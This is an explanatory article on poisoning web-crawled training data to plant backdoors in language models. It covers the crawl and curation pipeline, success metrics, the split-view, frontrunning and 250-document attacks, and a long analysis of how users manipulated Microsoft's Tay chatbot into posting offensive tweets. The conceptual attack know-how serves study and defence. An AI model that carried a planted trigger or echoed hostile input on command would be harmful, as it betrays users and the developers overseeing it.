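# Data poisoning of web-crawled training text as a route to backdoors in language models, with the 2016 Tay chatbot episode

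## How language models learn from web text, and what poisoning and backdoors are

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how a machine-learning model behaves. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are vulnerable to it because they learn largely from the public web, where nearly anyone can publish. Some poisoners only want to make a model worse, while others want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular condition is present in the input. People cite Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which turned abusive within a day of its release in 2016, as an early public case of poisoning. Researchers have since planted backdoors in many experimental models. It is harder to settle whether a stranger could do the same to a commercial model just by writing on the web, because several parties handle the text between its publication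 and its use in a finished model.

### From a web page to a finished model

The owner of a web page, such as a hobbyist's guide to pruning apple trees, decides what goes on it and whether visitors may leave comments. The owner can also use a small file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically, to stay away, but a crawler's operator can ignore it. Comments matter here because they let strangers add text to somebody else's page. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that comments are generally part of the page's plain text, so a crawler collects them with everything else.

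The crawler's operator controls the next step. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007. Its free archive holds over 300 billion pages, according to its *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* reports that the newest addition holds 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains, with about a third of the addresses new to the archive. The crawler gathered these pages in two weeks, and nobody reads that much material before releasing it.

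Large AI companies also run their own crawlers. Anthropic (2026) reports in its training-data disclosure for the model Claude Opus 5 that its crawler, ClaudeBot, collected data from March 2024 to July 2026. The company says that ClaudeBot respects robots.txt "where appropriate" and does not bypass paywalls or password protection.

From here on, the model's developer controls the process, first running an extraction program that strips out menus and page code and keeps the main text, then filtering the results. Commercial developers describe filtering only in outline. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, mentions "deduplication and classification" but gives no figures. The best public record comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases the data and code behind its models. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports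 how many documents remained after each step, starting from 104 Common Crawl snapshots running to the end of 2024.

| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Collected from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After rules on spam, adult sites, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
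| Used in the pretraining mix | 3.15 billion |

About one in eighty collected documents was used in training. The pruning page's chances were better than that, since many of the discarded documents were repeat captures of pages that were kept in another copy. For the last cut in the table, a small classifier rates each document's quality, and the team sorts the documents by topic and rating, drops the weakest and repeats the best up to seven times. So the pruning page might be missing from the final corpus, or it might appear there as many as seven times.

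Other developers filter in similar ways. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), describes two additional safety measures, a block on known malicious domains and a model that looks for content its policies prohibit. Neither measure establishes why someone wrote a passage. Graf and colleagues make the general point that curation filters judge the quality of whole documents and are not designed to detect adversarial text. A filter may still remove such text by accident.

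The chance that planted text gets through all this is its inclusion probability. Graf and colleagues calculate it by multiplying three chances:

P(included) = P(outsider can place the text) × P(crawl and extraction keep it) × P(filters keep it)

Each chance after the first is conditional on the text having passed the previous step. Site owners control the first chance, crawler operators and developers share control of the second, and developers control the third. The attacker directly controls none of them, so a successful experiment on a poisoned corpus does not by itself show that an outsider could have poisoned it.

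In the next step, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in the corpus, and after each batch the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about 76% of them from Common Crawl. A shorter stage of 100 billion tokens followed, with more mathematics, code and worked reasoning, though web pages still made up over a quarter of it.

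Post-training then turns the result into an assistant. The Olmo team used example conversations, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. At this stage, poisoned data can also enter by routes other than the web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often gather post-training data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

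After post-training, the developer fixes the weights and deploys the model or publishes it for others to download. The pruning page, like billions of other documents, has slightly changed those weights, but it isn't stored as a separate page that someone could simply delete. For the largest Olmo model, the stages up to the end of base training took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors, compared with about nine days for post-training. A developer who discovers poison in the corpus afterwards may therefore have to repeat the longest part of the work.

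### Lists of addresses and stored snapshots

Whether the developer receives the same page that the crawler saved, as assumed so far, depends on how the dataset is distributed. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two methods of distribution.

In one, the dataset's maker publishes a list of web addresses, usually with a caption or label for each, and every user downloads the content separately. LAION-5B, a list of five billion images with captions, works this way. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and makers of such lists also cite privacy and copyright as reasons not to distribute copies. The weakness is that the content at an address can change after the list is published. Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 list of 3.3 million images and found 2.9 million still online in 2023, of which only 1.1 million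 were identical to the originals. Nearly all of these changes were probably innocent, caused by resizing or re-encoding. But a user who does not compare the download with a fingerprint of the original cannot tell innocent changes from hostile ones. An attack that exploits this is called split-view poisoning.

The other arrangement is a stored snapshot. Common Crawl and Wikipedia periodically copy their content and publish the copy, so everyone who downloads a given snapshot gets the same text. Changing the live page later doesn't alter the snapshot, even if the change is a correction. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker exploits this by altering an editable page shortly before it is copied. Corpora for text models, such as Olmo's, rely heavily on snapshots, while most of the lists that Carlini and colleagues studied are used for models that handle images.

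### Poisoning, backdoors and how researchers measure them

Suppose a prankster wants a future chatbot to add the weather on Saturn to its answer whenever a question mentions Plumbury, a fictional town, and to behave normally otherwise. The prankster publishes web pages designed to teach it this behavior, and some of them end up in a training corpus. Publishing those pages is data poisoning. If it works, the added Saturn report is the backdoor, and the word "Plumbury" is its trigger.

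Poisoning does not have to involve a backdoor. A prankster who got the chatbot to bring up Saturn in every conversation would also have poisoned it, but the effect would be much easier to notice than a backdoor. Other poisoning without a backdoor is subtler. Graf and colleagues trained small models on planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, with no secret trigger, and measured how far the models' preferences moved.

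The attack success rate is the share of tests with the trigger present in which the planted behaviour appears. If testers ask 200 questions about Plumbury and 180 answers include the weather on Saturn, the rate is 90%. The term has a formal version for classifiers, programs that assign each input a label. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, let the attacker choose a target label *y* and a secret key *k*. The key defines a set Σ(*k*) of inputs that should set off the backdoor. For a classifier *f*, the attack success rate is then

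Pr[*f*(*x*) = *y*] for *x* in Σ(*k*)

and the attacker wants it high, say above 90%, while *f* stays accurate on ordinary inputs.

An attacker wants more from a backdoor than a high rate, so Souly and colleagues report two more figures in some of their experiments. Clean accuracy is the share of tests without the trigger in which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs containing something that only resembles the trigger, such as a question about Plumberry. If near-trigger accuracy is low, the backdoor goes off by mistake and users may notice.

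The poisoning rate is poisoned data as a share of all training data. Three hundred planted pages in a corpus of three billion make a rate of 0.00001%, or one in ten million. Doubling the corpus with clean pages halves the rate but leaves all 300 planted pages in place. Larger corpora therefore give some protection if an attack's success depends on the rate, because the attacker has to plant more text to keep up, but none if it depends on the number of planted pages. Rates from different studies may not be directly comparable, since some researchers count documents and others count tokens. A short planted comment on a long page could count as one whole poisoned document or as a small fraction of the page's tokens.

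### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Developers test models on questions or tasks set aside for the purpose, and a backdoor does nothing on those unless the trigger happens to be among them. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, put this as a simple condition. A user receives a model from an outside trainer and accepts it only if its accuracy on a private test set reaches some threshold *a*\*:

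accuracy(model, test set) ≥ *a*\*

The attacker only needs a model that meets that condition and misbehaves on other inputs, and can build one without seeing the test set. In the paper's experiment with street signs, the backdoored classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images, which is too small a drop for any sensible threshold to catch.

More testing of the same kind helps little. Suppose one natural question in ten million mentions the trigger, Plumbury, and a developer's tests contain 100,000 questions. The chance that any of them mentions it is about 1%. Even if one does, it produces only one strange answer among 100,000, which will not visibly change an average score. The developer would have to look for the trigger deliberately, without knowing what it is or whether there is one.

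Ordinary tests do catch cruder poisoning. Gu and colleagues discuss earlier work by Shen and colleagues on a system that learned from many users' contributions. Poisoning 10% of the training data made a classifier mislabel one class with 99% success, but a standard test set would probably have exposed this before anyone used the model.

### History: the 2017 papers and the move to language

Early poisoning research targeted systems such as spam filters, and most of it aimed to make a system perform worse overall. Two 2017 papers set the pattern for backdoors, both using images. In August Gu and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer could supply a classifier of handwritten digits or street signs with a backdoor in it. In December Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker could create a backdoor without controlling the training or knowing the model or the rest of the training data. About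 50 planted images among some 600,000 gave a face-recognition system a backdoor with a success rate above 90%. By 2021 Wallace and colleagues had extended poisoning to models that process language, and Schuster and colleagues to models that complete program code. Work on chatbot-style models began with the later stages of training. In 2023 Wan and colleagues poisoned example instructions, and Rando and Tramèr poisoned human feedback. Zhang and colleagues studied poisoning during pretraining in 2024.

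### Four problems that people confuse

News reports and even some technical writing use "poisoning" for almost any case in which bad text leads to bad output. Used this way, the word covers four different problems, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

In data poisoning, the attacker never accesses the developer's computers. The developer runs the training process as intended, but on a corpus that contains malicious text, and every copy of the resulting model inherits whatever the model learned from that text.

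The training corpus behind a tampered model file may be clean, because the attacker alters or retrains the model and then offers it to others, for instance as a download. This attacker has far more freedom than someone who can only publish web pages. In the scenario Gu and colleagues describe, the malicious trainer could add training examples, change the training settings or write the weights by hand. Better web filters would not help the victim, who needs some assurance about where the file came from.

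An attacker can manipulate a finished model without changing its weights by placing instructions or false claims in text the model will process, such as a web page it retrieves through a search. Hiding instructions in such text is called prompt injection. The effect normally ends once the text is no longer in the model's input, whereas a backdoor from training remains in the model wherever it runs.

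The same text can be both a prompt injection and training data. In August 2026, Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* reported on 584,107 files that websites had published to guide AI systems, a few of which contained prompt injections. These were presumably aimed at models visiting the sites, but they are now also in an archive that developers use to build training corpora. Finding hostile text in a crawl therefore does not establish that anyone was trying to poison a model, or that the text ever reached one.

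The remaining case is live learning, in which a system keeps updating itself from users' input while in service. Hostile users can therefore change it within hours, with no crawl or curation in between. Security researchers knew of this danger well before chatbots. Gu and colleagues mention Autograph, a program that learned to recognise malicious network traffic and updated itself as it ran. Chung and Mok showed that attackers could teach it to treat harmless traffic as an attack. A language model trained through the pipeline above does not learn this way, because its weights stay fixed during use. Users' conversations can still affect a later model if the developer trains on them, but the developer can filter them first.

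## Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, and whether its failure was data poisoning

Tay is usually cited as an example of a chatbot that learned bad behaviour from hostile users while in service. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets. Nobody seriously disputes that some users set out to make this happen, but people disagree about how they did it, and in particular whether Tay learned anything from them. If it did not, the episode was not data poisoning, which works by changing the data a system learns from.

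### From the launch to the second shutdown

Microsoft already ran a successful chatbot in China called XiaoIce, released in 2014, which the company said had 40 million users (NPR, 2016). Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times article about young people who turned to XiaoIce after a heartbreak or losing a job. Ars Technica noted that XiaoIce had apparently run without a major incident since late 2014. Tay was a similar product for Americans aged 18 to 24, available on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe.

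Before the launch, Microsoft built Tay from anonymised public data and material by a staff that included improvisational comedians, according to the company's description in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016). Microsoft expected Tay to improve through conversation after the launch, and told users that it would get smarter the more they chatted with it.

The abuse began the same day. On his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed events from tweets and forum posts. By his timeline, a thread about Tay opened at 11:00 on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan whose members enjoy baiting the public. For almost six hours they tried more or less random provocations and showed no sign of knowing how Tay worked. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered by accident that Tay would repeat whatever a person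 dictated after the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later instructions were on 4chan.

Tay had sent over 96,000 tweets by the time Microsoft suspended the account, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019). That is an average of 100 a minute. Many were harmless banter, but others denied the Holocaust, praised Hitler or abused women. *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) mentions offensive terms for a prominent female game developer. Microsoft deleted some of the worst tweets. In its first statement, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), the company blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

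Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote in a blog post on 25 March that he was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). Lee said a subset of people had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack, and admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack". Thomas complained that the post did not acknowledge the repeat command as the cause. Lee's wording is about equally consistent with Tay learning from its abusers and merely following their commands.

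Tay came back online on 30 March. It posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, according to *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016). It seemed to be stuck in a loop, replying to itself as well as to other accounts. It also tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police. Microsoft said staff had "inadvertently activated" the bot during testing (*Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter*, The Star, 2016). Nobody appears to have attacked Tay this time, so the second failure was Microsoft's alone. The company made the account private and never officially relaunched the bot. Its successor, Zo, appeared in December 2016.

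### The argument that users poisoned Tay

The most formal version of the poisoning account is in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) lists the episode as "Tay Poisoning", with 4chan users as the attackers and Microsoft as the reporter. The entry breaks the attack into four steps:

1. Users reached Tay through ordinary Twitter messages.
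2. Tay used its conversations as training data, so those messages gave them a way into the data.
3. They skewed the data by feeding Tay racist and offensive language over and over, using the repeat command.
4. Tay began to generate such language itself, even in conversations with innocent users who had not prompted it.

On the data-poisoning account, the repeat command was how the poisoned text reached Tay, so evidence that users relied heavily on the command does not refute that account.

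Microsoft's own descriptions of Tay support the second step. On launch day, a developer told BuzzFeed that Tay became smarter the more people talked to it. Walker (2016) cited this as a second part of the problem, alongside the repeat command. After the trouble started, Microsoft still called Tay "a machine learning project" in the statement that Ingram quotes. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) supports the last step, claiming that Tay internalised some of what the trolls taught it and repeated it unprompted.

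The mechanism is also plausible. Thomas, who does not think it explains the worst of Tay's tweets, quotes a developer on the forum Hacker News whose own chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after activation. The developer used the logs to trace the change to one particularly vitriolic user. Months later the bot had improved but still lapsed occasionally. If one person could do this to a hobbyist's bot without much effort, a crowd might well have done it to Tay.

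The argument lacks evidence of the same quality from Tay itself. MITRE's entry contains no logs or before-and-after comparison. It cites two incident databases, Lee's blog post and the IEEE Spectrum article. Its description of Tay "internalising" language and repeating it unprompted is very close to that article's wording, so the two should probably not count as independent sources. Microsoft's role as reporter is stronger evidence, since the company had access to the system. But the entry does not identify who at Microsoft supplied the account or what they had examined, and the entry dates from more than four years after the event.

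### The argument that Tay only echoed

An echo function needs no learning, because the program just copies the text that follows the command and posts it. If a user tells such a bot to repeat "turnips are a kind of cloud", it posts the sentence, but the bot itself does not change, and the next person who asks about turnips gets the same answer as before.

The security writer Davi Ottenheimer argued this point most forcefully, in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016). Ottenheimer reports analysing tens of thousands of tweets and finding that dictation was "almost always" the cause of the objectionable ones. The conversations were public, and anyone who opened the full thread could see the request to repeat just above the offensive reply. Most people never opened it, because the trolls circulated screenshots of the reply alone, which made it look like the bot's own opinion.

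Thomas publicly changed his mind and came to this view within a single day. The first version of his post argued that the echoed text had poisoned Tay by entering its language system, where the bot could reuse and remix it. He then searched for later uses of that text, found none, and added a note that his earlier paragraph was probably wrong. As far as he could tell, Tay had repeated the text only when told to.

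A second post, Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), tried to explain where the command came from. Older chatbots often ran on hand-written rules that matched a phrase and returned a set reply. ALICE, a free library of such rules, included some for requests to repeat things. Thomas inferred that Tay used ALICE or something like it, and that Microsoft had failed to remove a leftover rule. The post's evidence for this is rather weak. In the version of ALICE he tried, the exact phrase "repeat after me" produced only three dots, while a differently worded request produced an echo. That makes a hand-written rule plausible, but it does not connect Tay to ALICE. Ars Technica's post-mortem of 26 March was more cautious and left open whether the repeating was a built-in feature or something Tay had picked up.

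The echo argument also rests on fewer independent observers than it may seem. Ottenheimer's findings prompted Thomas's investigation, and Ottenheimer then cited Thomas's posts as "scientific proof", although Thomas had warned that he had no access to Tay's code or test results and might be wrong. Ottenheimer published only a small sample of conversations, which he describes as non-random. He also quotes a report by The Verge that many of the nastiest tweets were copies of what users had typed, but he leaves out the next sentence. In the text reproduced by Zeus News, that sentence adds that some of the weirder tweets came out unprompted.

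"Almost always" also allows for exceptions. Among 96,000 tweets, a cause behind one in a thousand would still account for 96.

### The argument that Microsoft should have expected it

A third group of critics cared less about how Tay failed than about the decision to release it. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, distinguish ordinary programs from what they call learning software, which is any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. An ordinary program's code is fixed on release, so if it misbehaves, the team can usually trace the error to a line and correct it. Learning software keeps changing after release, so its developers cannot be confident about what it will do. Miller and colleagues conclude that learning software always has this kind of vulnerability, and that developers should plan for it even if they cannot predict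 the particular attack.

They apply this to Lee's defence that Microsoft had filtered Tay's output, run user studies and stress-tested the bot. They count these precautions partly against Microsoft, because the precautions show that the company knew harm was possible. Their rule is that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". They had argued similarly in two earlier papers, writing in 2008 that whoever designs, buys, trains or deploys an artificial agent shares responsibility for its harms, and in 2011 that such agents should be "boringly predictable".

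Miller and colleagues' most practical suggestion is human monitoring for at least the first 24 hours. They argue that the public would then have seen none of the offensive tweets, and that the trolls, unable to tell whether anything had worked, would have lost their audience. That would be true only if staff had checked tweets before they went out. At 100 tweets a minute and five seconds per tweet, the job would have needed nine people at a time. Microsoft could have afforded that, or could have made Tay tweet less. Miller and colleagues also suggest that a bot might weigh the credibility of the people it learns from. They point to Candid, a social network that used learning software to score users' posts rather than to write posts, so that a mistake would affect one person instead of a large audience.

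Others made similar criticisms. According to IEEE Spectrum, Zoë Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of online abuse, argued that a bot learning to speak on Twitter would naturally learn some abuse, and that Microsoft should have planned for it. The AI expert Azeem Azhar said in MIT Technology Review that Microsoft should have had Tay refuse certain words or give a stock reply. Tay did have some stock replies. Thomas found one for Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video-game world, and Ars Technica found others for subjects such as the police killing of Eric Garner. Microsoft had evidently given some thought to trolls, but its stock replies covered too few subjects.

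Miller and colleagues' argument is weak where it assumes that learning caused the failure. If Tay was mostly obeying a hand-written command, the fault was in ordinary software, and a tester could have found and removed it before the launch. This is Thomas's diagnosis. He blames poor quality control and thinks Lee's talk of an unforeseen attack concealed something more mundane. The case for monitoring holds either way, because a person checking tweets would stop an echoed slur as readily as a learned one.

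Their definition also means that a current chatbot whose weights stay fixed does not count as learning software while people are using it, even though its developers have much the same difficulty tracing a bad output to its cause.

In *Talking to Bots*, Neff and Nagy (2016) approach responsibility from the users' side, asking how Twitter users viewed Tay's personality and actions. They use the case to re-examine theories of agency, which concern who or what can be said to act. Readers who took Tay for a character with opinions would see the disputed screenshots as evidence that it had been corrupted, while Ottenheimer saw a machine repeating what it was told.

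### What the public evidence can settle

The design criticism fits either account of the mechanism, so the evidence is needed mainly to distinguish echoing from learning. An offensive tweet could also have come from a third source, the data Microsoft collected before the launch, and each source would leave different traces. MIT Technology Review blamed the pre-launch data, asserting that Tay's training set "consisted of a bunch of nasty tweets".

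| Source of the offensive tweet | What one would expect to find | What observers reported |
|---|---|---|
| The repeat command | A request to repeat just above the tweet, in the same words | Many cases |
| Learning from abusive users | A planted phrase coming back later, in a conversation with somebody else | Thomas searched and found none |
| Data collected before the launch | Offensive replies to harmless messages from the first hour onwards | A few such replies, mostly at uncertain times |

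The first row is well supported. Ottenheimer, Thomas and The Verge all found the pattern in the tweets themselves, and people who favour the poisoning account accept that the command played a large part.

The other two rows are hard to tell apart, because both lead to offensive replies that nobody dictated. The most famous example is Tay's answer to a user who asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum presents this as language that trolls had taught the bot. Thomas checked the thread and found no request to repeat. He reads the reply as a typical mistake of a program that builds sentences from a large body of text. In his account, Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism often occur together in writing, and the program put them into a stock sentence pattern where they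 made no sense. He points out that the same pattern could have produced a reply calling Jesus the inventor of Christianity, which few people would have noticed.

Thomas's explanation seems better, since nobody has matched the sentence to anything the trolls typed. But it does not rule out learning. A few hours of messages about Hitler might have made the name more likely to turn up in such a pattern, and nobody outside Microsoft could have detected that shift from a handful of tweets.

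The same difficulty affects a reply that MIT Technology Review's reporter received on launch day. The reporter teased Tay about failing to choose between two pop singers and got back a crude remark about sexual violence. Since the message was harmless, the reply suggests that the bot had bad material in it from somewhere. If the exchange took place before the 4chan thread opened, it would point to the original data, but the article does not give the time.

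In Thomas's timeline, Tay was under attack for nearly six hours before anyone found the repeat command, and he saw no sign of poisoning in that period. The worst tweets came only after the instructions had spread, as one would expect if the command caused most of them. But if Tay learned from its conversations in batches, say overnight, the abuse could have entered its training data on Wednesday without affecting any tweets before the shutdown.

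The data Microsoft collected from Tay may have been poisoned even if poisoning did not cause the chatbot's behaviour. Microsoft had told a journalist that whatever Tay learned would "inform future products", so the abusive conversations could in principle have been used in a later system. There is no evidence that they were, and Microsoft would have been well placed to prevent it because it knew exactly which hours of data to discard.

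Microsoft could have settled most of this by publishing its logs, or even a description of how Tay chose its replies. It declined to tell NPR how it had written the algorithm, and Lee's post did not explain it either, so outsiders have had little evidence to go on. One anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay, and insisted that it was a search engine with no AI in it, no more to blame for its output than Google is after a "googlebomb". But a googlebomb also manipulates a system through its data, since outsiders plant links on the web so that a search engine returns the result they want.

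Most of Tay's notorious tweets probably repeated what users had written to it, which is not data poisoning. Learning from abusive users may explain some of the rest, but nobody has demonstrated this for even one tweet. "Poisoning" is a better description of what some users attempted than of anything they are known to have achieved.

### How Tay differs from a backdoor

Even if Tay's failure was data poisoning, it is a poor model for the hidden backdoors that worry developers of language models. MITRE's catalogue files Tay under *Poison Training Data*, which describes poisoning as a way for an attacker to embed vulnerabilities that "may not be easily detectable" and that an input containing a trigger activates later, but hardly any of this happened in March 2016.

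Tay's abusers acted openly. They posted their method on a public forum and spread the results as widely as they could, because their aim was to embarrass Microsoft. The company noticed within hours, whereas ordinary tests can miss a backdoor altogether.

The phrase "repeat after me" does look a little like a trigger, because a particular input set off a particular behaviour. Ottenheimer even calls the command a backdoor, though he admits to using the word "liberally", in its older sense of a way into a system that somebody forgot to secure. Users found this behaviour rather than planting it through training data. Tay would also repeat whatever text it was given, whereas a backdoor's author decides in advance what the trigger will produce. The command would still have a high attack success rate, since Tay reportedly complied whenever anyone used it. A high rate therefore does not prove that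 a model has a backdoor unless somebody also shows where the behaviour came from.

Tay echoed users' text within seconds, and anything it learned that day took effect within hours at most. Text planted on the web can take effect only after a crawl, curation and weeks of training. That delay gives the developer time to filter or discard the text, and it leaves the person who planted it without feedback. The 4chan users, by contrast, could try something, see Tay's reply at once and try again.

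Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether Tay's weights changed, or whether it had weights in the modern sense. Echoing users' words would not have changed them. Real learning might have, but Tay might also have learned by adding users' sentences to a store of possible replies. The difference matters for repair because an engineer can search a store for the offensive sentences and delete them, which is not possible with weights.

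Tay illustrates how quickly hostile people will organise when a system gives them an opening. The repeat command spread from its discoverer to a crowd in five minutes, and nobody was paying them. This suggests that web poisoning would not be limited by a shortage of motivated people. Tay provides no evidence on whether such people could get text through a crawl and curation, because its users sent their messages to it directly.

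### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft has described its lessons mostly in general terms. Lee took full responsibility for failing to foresee the attack and promised to bring Tay back only once the company could "better anticipate malicious intent". At the end of March 2016 the chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged that Tay was not yet good enough, but kept bots central to the company's plans, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Malfunctioning Chatbot Briefly Returns To Twitter*. Nadella later said Tay had greatly influenced how Microsoft approached AI, particularly its sense of accountability. In 2019 Diana Kelley, a senior security executive at the company, said the episode had broadened the knowledge of the team responsible. Microsoft did not explain in any of these statements what its engineers did about the repeat command or about learning from users.

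The clearest change was in Microsoft's next chatbot, Zo, which ran from 2016 to 2019 and shut down conversations about politics, religion and other contentious subjects. IEEE Spectrum reports that if a user persisted, Zo left with a line such as "im better than u bye". Blocking topics this way would help whether a chatbot was echoing an insult, had learned it from users or had picked it up from its original data. But it is crude, because it turns away sincere questions about religion along with the trolling. It also did not always work, as when Zo gave a BuzzFeed News reporter its opinion of the Quran.

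## The main views on how serious the threat is

The users who corrupted Tay could type directly to it. Anyone trying to poison a modern language model through the web needs their text to be crawled, pass filters and still have an effect after several stages of training, and researchers disagree about how much protection those steps give. Some hold that web poisoning is practical now and will get easier as models grow. Sceptics reply that laboratory experiments leave out most of the obstacles. Others worry less about the web than about ready-made models and datasets that developers download from unknown sources.

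### Web poisoning is practical and getting easier

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues called their attacks on ten popular datasets "immediately practical" and estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of a large image dataset. By "practical" they meant that an unskilled person with little money could get chosen content into datasets that people were still downloading. In slides for a talk on the work, they said there were some 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning but almost no real attacks. They thought this was because researchers tend to study what an attack could do without checking whether anyone could carry it out.

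Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning becomes easier as models and their training corpora grow, because a bigger corpus gives an attacker more places to plant text while the amount needed barely changes. They found that about 250 documents were enough at every model size they tested. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control some fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make larger corpora harder to poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution of the poison in a larger corpus.

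The experiments support the claim that attacks get no harder as training sets grow. The claim that they get easier also assumes that each attempt to plant a document is about as likely to succeed as before. The attacker still has to plant the same number of documents and has more places to plant them, but developers with more web text to choose from can also discard more of it.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, extended the argument to agents, models that take actions such as running commands on a computer. They planted backdoors during pretraining, and some survived post-training on clean data. They conclude that developers cannot rely on post-training to undo the effects of poisoned pretraining data. The attacks were more successful on larger models, so they expect the much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, though they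 could not afford to test this. However, their main experiments used a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which in a corpus the size of Olmo's would be nearly six billion tokens of planted text. The study is therefore better evidence that backdoors can survive post-training than that an outsider could plant them.

None of these teams followed a piece of text from a live website into a finished model. Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could get content into datasets, but when they trained a model on poisoned images, they had swapped those images into their own local copy. The other two teams put poison directly into their own corpora and cited Carlini and colleagues for the claim that a stranger could do the same. This leaves a gap in the argument, though with good reason, since a live test could harm people who later use the poisoned model.

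The people who hold this view worry about more than nonsense output. Vasilios Mavroudis, a co-author of the 250-document study, described two possibilities in an interview reported in *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI* (Nolan, 2025). A model might abandon its safety training when a prompt contains a particular phrase, or it might become less helpful to people whose questions reveal their language or culture. Mavroudis thinks testers would fairly easily notice a model that refused to answer at all, but could miss one that gave some people worse answers.

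### Laboratory results overstate the danger

The clearest sceptical statement is a position paper by He, Xing and colleagues (2025), *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*. They object that researchers usually assume, without justification, that an attacker can add or alter training data. They note that developers tend to keep their datasets private, clean crawled text heavily and supervise the people who produce post-training data. They add that an attacker who poisons one stage of training does not know what data or methods the developer will use in the next, and that later training may overwrite the effect. For instance, poisoned example instructions may stop working once the developer trains the model on human preferences.

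The point about privacy is weak for web-crawled text, because strangers who can't edit a private corpus can still publish a page that a crawler adds to it. The objection therefore depends mainly on how well the cleaning works.

Evidence is mixed on whether later training removes planted behaviour. Hu and colleagues found backdoors that survived it, especially in their larger models. But Graf and colleagues found that a planted preference for one company faded after instruction training, and that larger models kept less of it. The two teams planted different kinds of behaviour, so both trends may be real.

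Sceptics made a similar complaint before the current experiments. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) used a questionnaire to compare researchers' assumptions with how organisations actually use AI. Access to training data was often limited in the sample, and the paper concludes that poisoning research assumes attackers can alter impractically large fractions of it. That criticism is now somewhat weaker, because an attacker does not need to alter a large fraction if success depends on the number of poisoned documents.

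Much of the rest of the sceptical case comes from limitations that the worried researchers state themselves, though no single sceptic has brought it together. Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of simple behaviours and did not show that their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in that study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds above 13 billion parameters (the adjustable weights in a model) or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code. Earlier researchers had found such behaviour harder to plant. Hu and colleagues did plant a harmful action, but it was always the same one, and they do not know whether a backdoor that adapts to its situation would last as well. Ars Technica's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* adds that about 2,000 good examples practically eliminated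 a simple backdoor, a small number compared with the amount of safety training a commercial model receives.

The argument that attackers have easier options also has to be pieced together from separate findings. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, prompt injection succeeds about half the time if the attacker gets ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would need only about a 7% chance of working. Someone whose prompt injection fails can often try again within minutes, whereas a web poisoner may wait months and never learn whether the text reached a corpus. If the backdoor has an unusual trigger, someone must also get that trigger into the model's input later, which is much like prompt injection.

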